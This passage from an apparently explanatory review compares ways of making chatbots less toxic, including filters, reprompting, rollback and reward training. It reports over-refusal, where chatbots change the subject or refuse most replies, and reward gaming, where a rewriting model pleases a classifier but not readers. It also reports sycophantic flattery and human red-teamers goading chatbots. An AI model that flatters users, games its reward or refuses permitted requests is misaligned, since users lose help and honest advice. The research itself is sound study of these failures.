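A second test used toxic comments from Reddit, with automatic classifiers as judges:

| Chatbot | Disagreed with the comment | Agreed | Reply classified as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 41.0% |
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
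| Prost, rule then reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

Judged by the last column alone, Instruct GPT-3 looks best, and it stayed neutral 90% of the time. In that column, the version of Prost that disagreed most looks as offensive as BlenderBot 1, which agreed with nearly a quarter of the toxic comments. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier misread sentences such as "It's not right to think gays are animals", in which the chatbot repeats a slur to reject it. They also argue that a neutral answer to a bigot can come across as approval.

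### Putting a rule in the prompt

The same team built Canary, a model that reads a conversation, labels how much caution it needs and writes the relevant rules of thumb. A developer can add these rules to the prompt of any chatbot. This is reprompting with a positive signal, because the prompt contains rules to follow instead of a rejected draft and its verdict. The reply is sampled from p(y | x, r), where r is the rules. The user waits for Canary to run, but not for the chatbot to write a second reply.

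The researchers tested this on 600 dialogues that Canary had not labelled as casual. Judges preferred replies written with Canary's rules two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and on prosociality. With the rules, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and beat it on prosociality. The comparison was with the same model without rules, so a plain instruction to disagree politely might have achieved part of the gain.

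Canary's label was right 77% of the time. It sometimes wrote irrelevant rules or treated harmless chat as a problem, so the chatbot might lecture a traveller on morals when they ask for a refund. However, a developer can change the rules without retraining the chatbot.

### Predicting how the conversation will continue

Instead of judging the reply itself, a reward can depend on what the reply is likely to lead to. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, tried this with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful post. They collected real exchanges from 39 Reddit communities and measured how uncivil each conversation became after the counterspeech:

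S = α · Σ√uᵢ − (1 − α) · Σ√cᵢ

Here uᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers of uncivil and civil comments by participant i, and α is 0.8. Because of the square roots, the same number of uncivil comments raises the score more when more people wrote them. Four uncivil comments add 1.6 if one person wrote them all, and 3.2 if four people wrote one each. The team also recorded whether the author of the hateful post stayed away, came back with more hate, or came back without it. They considered the last outcome the best, as a sign that the person had changed their behaviour.

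They then trained two classifiers to predict these outcomes from the hateful post and the reply. Such predictions are shaky, because much depends on who is involved and what else they read. In earlier work, similar classifiers had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 when choosing which of two replies had led to the more civil conversation. For reinforcement learning, the best predicted outcome earned a reward of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, with a KL penalty. All the methods in the table started from Llama 2 7B:

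| Method | Predicted to stay civil | Predicted non-hateful return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for counterspeech | 23% | 18% |
| Request that mentions civility | 54% | 49% |
| The same request, best of ten replies for civility | 86% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on replies that had led to civil conversations | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning for civility | 77% | 71% |
| Crowdworkers' replies, for comparison | 27% | 37% |

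The same classifier picked the best of ten replies and scored them, so the high score of 86% was almost guaranteed. The other column is a somewhat fairer test because neither method was optimized for it. In that column, reinforcement learning for civility scored 71%, compared with 55% for picking the best of ten. However, both classifiers were trained on Reddit conversations and probably share some errors.

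Two graduate assistants rated 50 replies per method and ranked the methods differently. They considered 80% of the replies from a model fine-tuned on experts' counterspeech likely to be effective, compared with 72% for reinforcement learning and 54% for the best of ten. The gap between the first two is only four replies. The best-of-ten replies scored poorly partly because many were essays, letters or scripts for several speakers, which look absurd under a Reddit post and which the outcome classifier did not penalise.

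When Hong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on crowdworkers' replies, the variety of its vocabulary fell almost to zero. The model had apparently settled on a few safe sentences, like BlenderBot with its stock request to explain.

### Appropriateness against meaning

A reward for good manners can also remove what a text was trying to express. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, measured this trade-off on arguments from online debates. Their classifier for appropriateness covers more than toxicity, including excessive emotion and a lack of interest in other people's opinions. The reward for a rewrite ŷ of an argument x was

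r = α · similarity(x, ŷ) + (1 − α) · appropriateness(ŷ)

minus a KL penalty. The starting point was a version of LLaMA that simply followed a request to rewrite, and the team trained four models from it with different weights. People rated the results from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, from which the researchers worked out an average rank among the six sets of rewrites.

| Rewrites by | Accepted by the classifier | Appropriateness, human rating | Meaning kept, human rating | Average rank |
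|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before training | 62% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Appropriateness only | 96% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Mostly appropriateness | 93% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 83% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Mostly similarity | 37% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Hired writers | 77% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Readers most liked the rewrites from the model that preserved the least meaning, and even preferred them to those by the hired writers. Some raters noticed that the model had reversed an argument, for example by changing "not" to "is", or had added counterarguments until the text took no side. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked only readers, and the people who wrote the original arguments might have ranked the rewrites differently.

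For the model with equal weights, training raised the classifier's acceptance rate from 62% to 83%, but human raters considered its rewrites slightly less appropriate than those from before training. The model had learned to make changes that led the classifier to accept more rewrites but that readers did not notice or did not like.

In a chatbot, the similarity term could compare a revised reply with the first draft. This would help preserve the refund details in the railway example, but it would also preserve any prejudice in the draft.

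### Classifiers for curiosity, compassion and reasoning

Jigsaw built classifiers for good qualities as well as bad ones. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists seven "bridging" attributes in Perspective: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) defines curiosity as trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions, compassion as showing concern for other people's feelings, and reasoning as making specific, well-argued points without provocation.

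In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) tested three such classifiers at Jigsaw on 460 American news readers. Each reader saw ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide, either in the newspaper's order or with the most constructive, most curious or most personal ones on top. For the political piece, putting curious comments first raised the average ratings for trustworthiness from 1.89 to 2.33 and for informativeness from 2.13 to 2.65. Putting constructive comments first had about the same effect, while putting personal stories first had none. For the restaurant guide, putting curious comments first did not improve the ratings, because readers wanted recommendations and complained that nobody was giving any information.

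Topics differ in the same way for a chatbot. Curiosity suits a political argument, but the traveller with a wrong booking wants a new ticket and would be annoyed by a string of curious questions. Some attributes also make poor rewards because they describe comments written by people. A chatbot has no personal experiences, so rewarding it for personal stories would teach it to invent them.

These studies used the scores to rank or analyse people's comments, not to train chatbots. The attributes may also fail to measure the quality a developer wants. For example, *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that they do not correspond closely to intellectual humility. Jigsaw will also withdraw the attributes along with the rest of Perspective.

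### Rewards for empathy

Recent work on prosocial rewards has focused on empathy. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user from a script with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every chatbot reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated the user's emotion score, which ranged from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward.

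On a benchmark that works in the same way, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o's 79.9. The trained model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained without this step scored 61.7 and tended to offer generic comfort such as "You're not alone". DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. In everyday small talk with simulated users, the score rose only from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of GPT-4o's 80.9.

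Other teams use judges instead of a simulated conversation. *Empathy-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to tell empathetic from unempathetic answers to people seeking mental-health support. *PERM* (2026) combines three scores: how well the chatbot understands the user's feelings, how well it expresses that understanding, and whether the user would feel understood. It takes their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so that two high scores can't make up for a low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average.

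All these rewards favour replies that make the user feel better, which can conflict with considerate behaviour towards other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with one of two chatbots. The first endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the second did so less often. People who talked to the first chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

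Such flattery is polite, so a toxicity classifier would not detect it, and a reward based on user ratings would encourage it. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a related problem with empathy rewards: users' stated preferences may differ from what they need at that moment, so a reward model trained on their own assessments can favor the wrong replies. Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. A prosocial reward would therefore have to account for people outside the conversation.

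### Contested values and preaching

Critics can object that "prosocial" is a euphemism for the values of whoever wrote the rules, and ProsocialDialog gives them some support. Nearly all of its crowdworkers lived in the United States, and most were white and leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues concede that their rules may favour majority opinions and that popular agreement does not make a rule morally correct. They published each worker's safety labels separately so that disagreements remain visible, and they kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that others could replace its rules.

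A chatbot trained without prosocial rewards is still not neutral, because a toxicity classifier also reflects its raters' values. Some values are more widely shared than others. Most people would accept a rule against insulting customers, but they would disagree about rules on how to raise children or talk about religion. A narrow set of rules written for the chatbot's purpose avoids much of this disagreement.

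Prosocial replies can also fail by preaching, because people may reject advice they agree with if it sounds condescending. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) warns that people who post hate may experience counterspeech as coercion and hold their beliefs more firmly. *How ChatGPT*, a column in BBC Science Focus, is more optimistic, arguing that people feel less judged by a machine than by a person. Field experiments have since tested whether this optimism is justified.

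### Behaviour of real users

Hong's and Wang's teams trained models with prosocial rewards but evaluated them with classifiers, hired raters and simulated users. The studies of real users tested other systems, with mixed results.

For *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 machine-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement with the tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20%. This measures how other users reacted to the tweets, not whether the people who wrote them became less hateful.

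Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) report in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* that an experiment by Bär and colleagues, which measured later posts, found that machine-written replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced hateful posting. In their own survey experiment, Cima and colleagues found that adding the conversation and the user's history to the prompt made replies seem more persuasive, but several other ways of tailoring replies made them worse.

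Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Taming toxic talk*. With the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they recruited 893 people who had recently had a toxic comment removed. Some talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a randomly chosen control group did not. The first chatbots asked about the removed comment, and many users found them condescending. A second set took a more casual tone and asked about online behaviour in general. Hostility appeared in 11% of the second set's conversations, down from 29%, and users reflected on their own behaviour in 34%, up from 12%. However, only 9% of people accepted the second set's gentler invitation, compared with 20% for the first, so part of the improvement may come from who agreed to talk.

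Over the following four weeks, neither set of chatbots had a statistically significant effect on the toxicity of users' comments or on how often moderators removed them. Some users had thanked the chatbot and promised to do better, but Foote and colleagues suggest that these users mostly had little to improve because they rarely posted toxic comments anyway. Users with the most toxic histories were the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

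## Studies that compare the methods

Most published figures do not show whether reinforcement learning, reprompting or output filtering removes the most toxicity with the least loss of usefulness, because each team tested one method on its own chatbot, with its own prompts and classifier. A few studies tested two or more methods side by side, and how much can be learned from them depends on what the researchers kept the same.

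### What a fair comparison needs

A study that compares the methods should apply them all to the same chatbot. A chatbot that insults 20% of hostile users has more room to improve than one that insults 2%, and one that follows instructions well will gain more from reprompting. The study should also use the same prompts for every method, since a method that works under mild provocation may fail on prompts that nearly always lead to insults. Every method should use the same classifier, because otherwise a good classifier can make a poor method look better than the others.

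Every method has a setting that controls how strict it is, such as a filter's threshold, the number of reprompting rounds or the size of the penalty in a reinforcement learning reward. A strict version of one method will usually look safer than a lenient version of another, so researchers should try several settings of each. They also have to measure usefulness, because a chatbot can avoid toxic replies by refusing every request. Some of the test messages should be ordinary, since ordinary messages make up most of a chatbot's traffic.

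A study should not measure a chatbot's toxicity with the same classifier that was used to reduce it. In the earlier example, a filter misses 40 of 200 toxic drafts. If the same classifier then scores the replies that users saw, it flags none of them, because it has already passed them all, including the 40 toxic ones. The same problem arises with a reprompting loop that runs until the score is low enough. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning can still write replies that the classifier flags, so its measured toxicity need not be zero. But training also rewards wording whose toxicity the classifier underrates, so measured toxicity can fall faster than real toxicity.

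A second classifier can find the toxic replies that the filter missed only if it makes different mistakes. One that catches 80% of toxic text, with errors unrelated to the first classifier's, would flag 32 of the 40 missed replies. One trained on the same ratings might miss the same veiled insults and flag hardly any. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) therefore object to any automatic evaluation of a filtered chatbot and recommend human judges instead. They argue that the filter looks perfect when evaluated with the same classifier, and that with a different one, much of the result depends on how similar the two are. The 2021 resampling test by Welbl and colleagues illustrates their point. The filter was trained on ratings that Jigsaw had published and evaluated with Jigsaw's own classifier, Perspective, so both may have missed some of the same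 toxic text.

### A filter compared with built-in safety

Xu and colleagues at Facebook came closer to these standards than most later researchers, although their chatbot, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, is now only of historical interest. In one arrangement, a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft. If it flagged either, the user instead saw "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" followed by a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087.

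In the other arrangement, which they call "baked-in" safety, the researchers used the classifier only on the training data. Wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot then learned to imitate the edited conversations, and no classifier ran afterwards. This is not reinforcement learning, because the chatbot never received a score for its own replies. But both methods use the classifier's output to shape the chatbot's parameters, so the experiment is indirect evidence about the difference between training and filtering.

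For the test, crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and tried to goad them into offensive replies. The team set aside 180 of these dialogues, had each version of the chatbot write the next reply, and asked three people to judge every reply. In a separate test, people read ordinary conversations with two chatbots and chose which one they would rather talk to at length.

| Version | Acceptable replies to goading | Preferred to the original in ordinary conversation |
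|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% | – |
| Filter, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Built-in safety, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% |
| Filter, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 83.9% | 51% |
| Built-in safety, classifier with extra machine-labelled data | 78.3% | 49% |
| Filter, classifier trained on goading conversations | 94.4% | 47% |

The team used two classifiers both to filter replies and to edit training data, and the filter did better than built-in safety with each. The gap was 21 of the 180 replies with the first classifier, which is unlikely to be luck, but only 10 with the second, which could be. The filter in the last row had a further advantage because its classifier had learned from conversations collected in the same way as the test. The team didn't use that classifier to edit training data, so its score of 94.4% is better evidence of the value of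 realistic training examples than of the value of filtering.

The standard for an acceptable reply is also low, because a reply can pass without responding to what the user said. When a user announced that women belong in the home, the original chatbot agreed, and the version with built-in safety proposed talking about Piccadilly Circus, which passes because it offends nobody. None of the preferences in the last column differs significantly from an even split, which suggests that neither method spoils friendly conversation. However, in those conversations the filter with the standard classifier changed the subject in only 2.6% of replies, and the corresponding built-in version practically never did, so the preferences are weak evidence of how people react when the chatbot does change the subject.

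The wording the chatbot learned may also matter. The team trained another version to give a bland apology instead of changing the topic, and people preferred the original by 60% to 40%, a significant difference.

The study also shows how much a single setting can change a result. The team could make built-in safety stricter by drawing edited examples more often during training. They tested this on Reddit comments, with an older classifier as judge:

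| Weight of edited examples | Replies flagged | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 10.0% | – |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

The human judges evaluated the version with a weight of 1.5. Many of its changes of subject were probably unnecessary, since the same classifier flagged only 16.5% of people's replies to such comments. The heaviest weight has the best result in the middle column, but it produces a chatbot that evades two comments in three.

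That column can also mislead about safety. The team trained another chatbot from scratch on edited data, and the older classifier flagged just 0.1% of its replies to Reddit comments. But human judges accepted only 68.3% of its replies in the goading conversations, a lower share than for either built-in version in the first table. The two tests used different messages, but a developer who relied on the automatic test would have picked the chatbot that human judges rated worst of the three.

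### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind (2022) added reinforcement learning to the comparison with Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and cites evidence. Its developers split good behaviour into rules written in ordinary language and asked raters about each rule separately. They used these ratings to train a model that takes a rule and a reply and estimates whether the reply breaks the rule. They could use the model's score as a reward during training or for reranking, which here means resampling and keeping the reply with the best score. The experiments tested reinforcement learning, reranking and the two together.

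Human participants then tried to trick each chatbot into breaking the rules. They succeeded 8% of the time against Sparrow and about three times as often against the original dialogue model. Participants also judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions, so it was not simply refusing to answer.

DeepMind had people judge both safety and usefulness, which avoided the circularity of using an automatic judge. But its main comparison is between the finished chatbot and the original model, so it measures the effect of all the changes together, not how much either method contributed. The 8% figure also counts violations of any rule, so it is not a toxicity rate.

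Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers became better at provoking a chatbot as a conversation went on, and with each conversation they completed. A chatbot tested by practised participants will therefore look worse than one tested by beginners. Using the same fixed dialogues for every chatbot removes this difference, but their provocations come from attempts on other chatbots and may miss the weaknesses of a new one. Live participants can adapt their approach, so they resemble real attackers more closely.

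### Reprompting beside PPO and Quark

The results in the CRITIC paper are not a ranking of the methods, because reprompting and reinforcement learning were tested on different models. Gou and colleagues list their reprompting results in the same table as results for two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and Quark, and conclude that reprompting performs on a par with the trained models. The final probabilities of toxicity were similar, at 0.040 for ChatGPT with reprompting, 0.044 for GPT-2 with PPO and 0.035 for GPT-2 with Quark.

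However, the models started at very different toxicity levels, 0.192 for ChatGPT and 0.520 for GPT-2. Relative to those levels, reprompting removed 79% of the measured toxicity, PPO 92% and Quark 93%. These percentages don't show which method works best either, because the last few toxic replies may be the hardest to remove, and ChatGPT had already gone through a good deal of training before the experiment.

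All three methods used Perspective's scores, and so did their evaluation. CRITIC's loop stops once the score falls below 10%, and the benchmark counts a reply as toxic only above 50%. No reply that ends the loop early can therefore count as toxic, even if a person would consider it toxic. The remaining toxicity of 0.040 comes entirely from replies that still scored above 50% after four rounds.

CRITIC was also scored with a later version of Perspective than PPO and Quark. Gou and colleagues collected their results between January and April 2023, about a year after PPO and Quark were scored. Jigsaw's updates had lowered many scores by then, so CRITIC's toxicity scores were probably lower than the earlier version would have given.

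The table's rows are not directly comparable, as the fluency figures show most clearly. The table gives a perplexity of 11.31 for untrained GPT-2 and 14.54 for ChatGPT. Lower perplexity is taken to mean greater fluency, so these figures would rank GPT-2, a model from 2019, above ChatGPT. Gou and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to calculate perplexity for their own rows and took the GPT-2 rows from earlier work.

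The copied row for Self-Correct allows a somewhat closer comparison. This method trains a separate model to revise drafts, using pairs of more and less toxic texts chosen with Perspective. On GPT-2, its probability of toxicity was 0.026 and its perplexity was 11.81, both slightly lower than for PPO and Quark. A trained reviser can thus apparently match reinforcement learning on the same base model, at least as measured by Perspective. However, running the reviser adds computation every time someone uses the chatbot.

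Gou and colleagues explain that they kept the trained methods on GPT-2 because reproducing them with large models would be difficult. Running CRITIC on GPT-2 would hardly have been fairer, since GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and would probably revise badly. A fair comparison needs an open chatbot that researchers can both train and instruct.

### Different interventions on one chatbot

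Hu and colleagues tested CARE, the rollback method, on the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B without training it further. They used the same questions and the same guard for every intervention, and did not use the guard to judge the results.

They also tried the rivals of self-criticism at several strengths. Contrastive decoding gave these results when the system used it only after a rollback:

| Strength (α) | Harmful replies | Quality |
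|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain redraw) | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 56.93 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 57.70 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 54.53 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Self-criticism, for comparison | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Contrastive decoding was less safe than self-criticism at every strength tested, and the strengths with higher quality left at least twice as many harmful replies. One badly chosen setting therefore does not explain the advantage of self-criticism.

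A third competing method, Args decoding, used the guard's score as a reward to favour safer candidates for each next word as the chatbot wrote. At full strength after a rollback, it left 6.59% of replies harmful with a quality score of 56.20, compared with 11.59% and 53.12 when it was applied to every reply from the start. This experiment alone suggests that a guard is more useful for deciding when to intervene than for choosing every word. It doesn't test reinforcement learning, because Args decoding doesn't train the chatbot.

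The team also tested a variant that needs less computation. It rolls back only once, then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the reply without further checks. At full strength, it lowered harmful replies to 3.54%, the lowest rate among these results, but quality fell to 45.41. Users waited for about 40 tokens, instead of the full version's 58. This variant would suit developers who care mainly about safety and speed, but self-criticism would be the better choice for quality.

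All these methods rewrite or redraw text during generation. The experiment didn't include a trained chatbot or a simple filter with a canned reply. All its questions were meant to provoke unsafe replies, so the quality scores don't measure the effect on everyday requests.

### Training and rollback on Qwen3-4B

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning and reprompting comes from two experiments in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The Qwen team presents them as separate applications of its guard and doesn't compare them. In the first, the team trained Qwen3-4B with the hybrid reward. In the second, it ran CARE on the original Qwen3-4B, with Stream Qwen3Guard as the guard, a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five retries.

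The untrained chatbot has identical safety scores in both experiments, according to both judges, so the test messages were almost certainly the same. Set side by side, the results are:

| Mode | Method | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Waiting, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Neither | 47.5% | 64.7% | – |
| No reasoning | Hybrid-reward training | 86.5% | 98.1% | – |
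| No reasoning | Rollback | 85.7% | 95.7% | 70 |
| With reasoning | Neither | 43.8% | 59.0% | – |
| With reasoning | Hybrid-reward training | 83.4% | 97.4% | – |
| With reasoning | Rollback | 72.0% | 88.9% | 101 |

When the chatbot answered without written reasoning, training and rollback differed by only 0.8 percentage points in Qwen3-235B's ratings. If both experiments used all 2,210 test messages, that is about 18 replies, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer with WildGuard, which classified 1.9% of replies as unsafe after training and 4.3% with rollback. With written reasoning, training did much better than rollback in both models' ratings.

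Rollback probably works less well in the second mode because reasoning is long and informal. The Qwen team found that its streaming guard recognises unsafe reasoning late, and CARE can delete only the last 40 tokens. If the guard reacts after 100 tokens, most of the text that led to the unsafe content remains. The waiting times fit this explanation. They were 70 tokens in the first mode and 101 in the second, including the 40 that fill the buffer, which corresponds to about 0.75 and 1.5 rollbacks per reply. The system therefore intervened twice as often in the second mode and still left more replies unsafe. At 40 tokens a second, users would wait about 1.8 seconds in the first mode and 2.5 in the second. The trained chatbot adds no such delay.

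The two experiments meet several of the requirements for a fair comparison. They used the same chatbot and closely related guards with 4 billion parameters each. The full-reply guard used for training was slightly more accurate, with an average F1 of 83.7 on English replies, compared with 81.8 for the streaming guard.

Training also benefited from the choice of messages. Both the training and the test messages came from WildJailbreak, so the chatbot could learn the kinds of disguise used in that collection. Rollback had no such benefit because it doesn't train the chatbot. Testing on messages from a different source would show how much of training's lead depends on this familiarity.

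The judges were only partly independent of the guards. An earlier version of Qwen3-235B labelled some of the guards' training data, so that judge and the guards may make the same mistakes. WildGuard comes from a different team, so it is reassuring that its results put the methods in the same order.

The results don't show which method leaves the chatbot more useful, because the Qwen team reports how often the trained chatbot refused but gives no refusal rate for rollback. CARE's instruction has the chatbot apologise and criticise itself, after which many replies may well continue as refusals. The 85.7% safety rate with rollback could therefore come from a chatbot that finds harmless ways to help, or from one that mostly refuses, like the version trained with the guard-only reward.

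The gains in quality can't be compared directly, because the team measured the trained chatbot on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge, and the chatbot with rollback in a similar test with Qwen3-235B as judge. Without reasoning, the same untrained chatbot scored 9.5 on the first test and 50.0 on the second. Training raised the first score to 10.7, and rollback raised the second to 66.4. The second gain is surprisingly large, because Hu and colleagues found that quality declined gradually as they intervened more. Perhaps the judge rated safe answers higher than unsafe ones, in which case the quality score also partly measures safety.

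The comparison also lacks a simple output filter, which might have done well. Before either intervention, Qwen3-235B classified 52.5% of the replies as unsafe. A filter that caught 74% of those and replaced them with a canned reply would have matched the trained chatbot's 86.5% rate of safe replies, and current guards can often catch that many. It would also have replaced at least 39% of all answers. Without this baseline, readers can't tell how much of rollback's safety comes from rewriting and how much from the guard's ability to detect unsafe text. The methods could also rank differently on insults alone.

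| Study | Methods compared | Result | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Filter and built-in safety, using the same classifier | 87.2% and 75.6% of replies to goading were acceptable | A change of subject counts as acceptable, and there was no reinforcement learning |
| Welbl and colleagues, 2021 | Resampling filter and training on cleaned data | Probability of toxicity of 0.31 and 0.41 on toxic prompts | The model continued web text and did not hold conversations |
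| DeepMind, 2022 | Reinforcement learning, reranking and both | Participants made Sparrow break rules 8% of the time, and the original model about 24% | The headline figures don't separate the methods |
| Gou and colleagues, 2023 | Reprompting, beside earlier results for PPO and Quark | Probability of toxicity of 0.040, 0.044 and 0.035 | Different base models, with Perspective as both guide and judge |
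| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Redrawing, contrastive decoding and self-criticism after a rollback | 10.06%, 4.57% and 4.53% of replies were harmful | No trained chatbot and no simple filter |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025 | Hybrid-reward training and rollback | 86.5% and 85.7% safe without reasoning, 83.4% and 72.0% with it | No refusal rate for rollback, no shared quality measure and no simple filter |

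## How each method passes on the classifier's errors

The studies above measured how many bad replies each method removes, but the methods also differ in which good replies they remove when the classifier is wrong. A filter and a reward based on the same classifier can leave a chatbot with very different replies, even if both let hardly any insults through.

### Two target distributions

Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the original chatbot gives reply y to message x. Let a(y) be 1 if the classifier accepts the reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the share of drafts that pass. If a filter redraws until a draft passes, the user can see y on the first draw, or on the second after one failure, and so on. The probabilities add up to

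p₀(y | x) · a(y) · [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = p₀(y | x) · a(y) / A

Filtering removes rejected replies and multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by 1/A, where A is the probability that a reply passes the filter. If one accepted reply was twice as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

Training with a KL penalty has a different target, the ideal solution p* = p₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. In a short proof, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the training objective for any candidate distribution q:

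J(q) = E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀) = β · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)]

Z does not depend on q, and the last KL term is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the unique best solution. Under p*, the probability of each accepted reply grows or shrinks according to its own reward, rather than by the same factor for all accepted replies.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets p₀ as a prior belief about what to write, exp(r/β) as evidence and p* as the updated belief. On this view, training and filtering both approximate the target distribution p*, training by adjusting the chatbot's parameters and filtering by drawing samples and discarding some. Either method can fail because the target is wrong or because the approximation is poor. The classifier's errors are part of the target, so a better training algorithm will only reproduce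 them more accurately.

### A worked example

Suppose a traveller uses a slur about a ticket inspector while asking for a refund. The railway chatbot has three possible replies, with invented probabilities and toxicity scores:

- an insult, with a probability of 20% and a score of 0.9
- a bland refusal, with a probability of 30% and a score of 0.02
- a constructive answer that starts the refund and quotes the slur to object to it, with a probability of 50% and a score of 0.30

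A filter with a threshold of 0.5 rejects only the insult. The other two replies keep their ratio of 3 to 5, so users see the refusal 37.5% of the time and the constructive answer 62.5%.

Now suppose the developer trains the chatbot with a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score and β = 0.1. The three replies get these weights before rescaling:

- insult: 0.2 · exp(0.10/0.1) = 0.54
- refusal: 0.3 · exp(0.98/0.1) = 5,410
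- constructive answer: 0.5 · exp(0.70/0.1) = 548

After rescaling, the probability of the refusal is 91% and that of the constructive answer is 9%, while the insult falls to about one reply in 11,000. The classifier rated both civil replies as more likely harmless than toxic, but the gap of 0.28 between their scores multiplied the odds in favour of the refusal by exp(2.8), or about 16. This gap did not affect the filter because both scores were below its threshold.

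Training also moved the chatbot further from its original behaviour than necessary to remove the insult. The KL divergence from the original is 0.22 for the filter's distribution and 0.85 for the trained chatbot's. Dymetman shows that no distribution that excludes rejected replies is closer to the original than the filter's.

The classifier's mistakes have different effects under the two methods. In the second case below, the classifier scores the constructive answer at 0.55 because of the quoted slur. In the third, it scores the veiled insult at only 0.20.

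| Case | Method | Insult | Refusal | Constructive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Filter | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Original scores | Training | 0.01% | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Constructive answer scored 0.55 | Filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Constructive answer scored 0.55 | Training | 0.01% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Insult scored 0.20 | Filter | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Insult scored 0.20 | Training | 9.1% | 82.5% | 8.4% |

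A filter's errors depend entirely on the threshold. The filter passes the constructive answer unchanged at a score of 0.49 and blocks it at 0.51. With training, every difference in score affects the result, including those between harmless replies. In the last row, training has cut veiled insults by more than half, but only because refusals have replaced most other replies. The veiled insult is now more common than the constructive answer, which was originally two and a half times as likely as the insult.

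### Reprompting and best-of-K

A canned reply, a redraw and a revision all fit one formula:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · a(y) + (1 − A) · q(y | x)

Here q is the distribution of what the system shows after rejecting a draft. With a canned reply, q puts all its probability on that one message. With reprompting, q covers the revisions that the system finally shows. Drafts that pass the first check keep their original probability, so in the example these methods can change only the 20% of replies that the classifier rejected. Even if every revision were a refusal, users would see refusals 50% of the time, far below the 91% after training.

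Keeping the best-scored of K replies is also a form of output filtering, but it is an exception. It has no threshold, so it always picks a refusal if any of the drafts is one. With K = 4, that happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which leaves the constructive answer at 24%. A developer can avoid this by stopping at the first reply that scores below a threshold.

### Pass/fail rewards

A developer can make training behave more like a filter by using a pass/fail reward of 1 for accepted replies and 0 for rejected ones, which keeps the two civil replies at their ratio of 3 to 5. The share of replies that pass becomes

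A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

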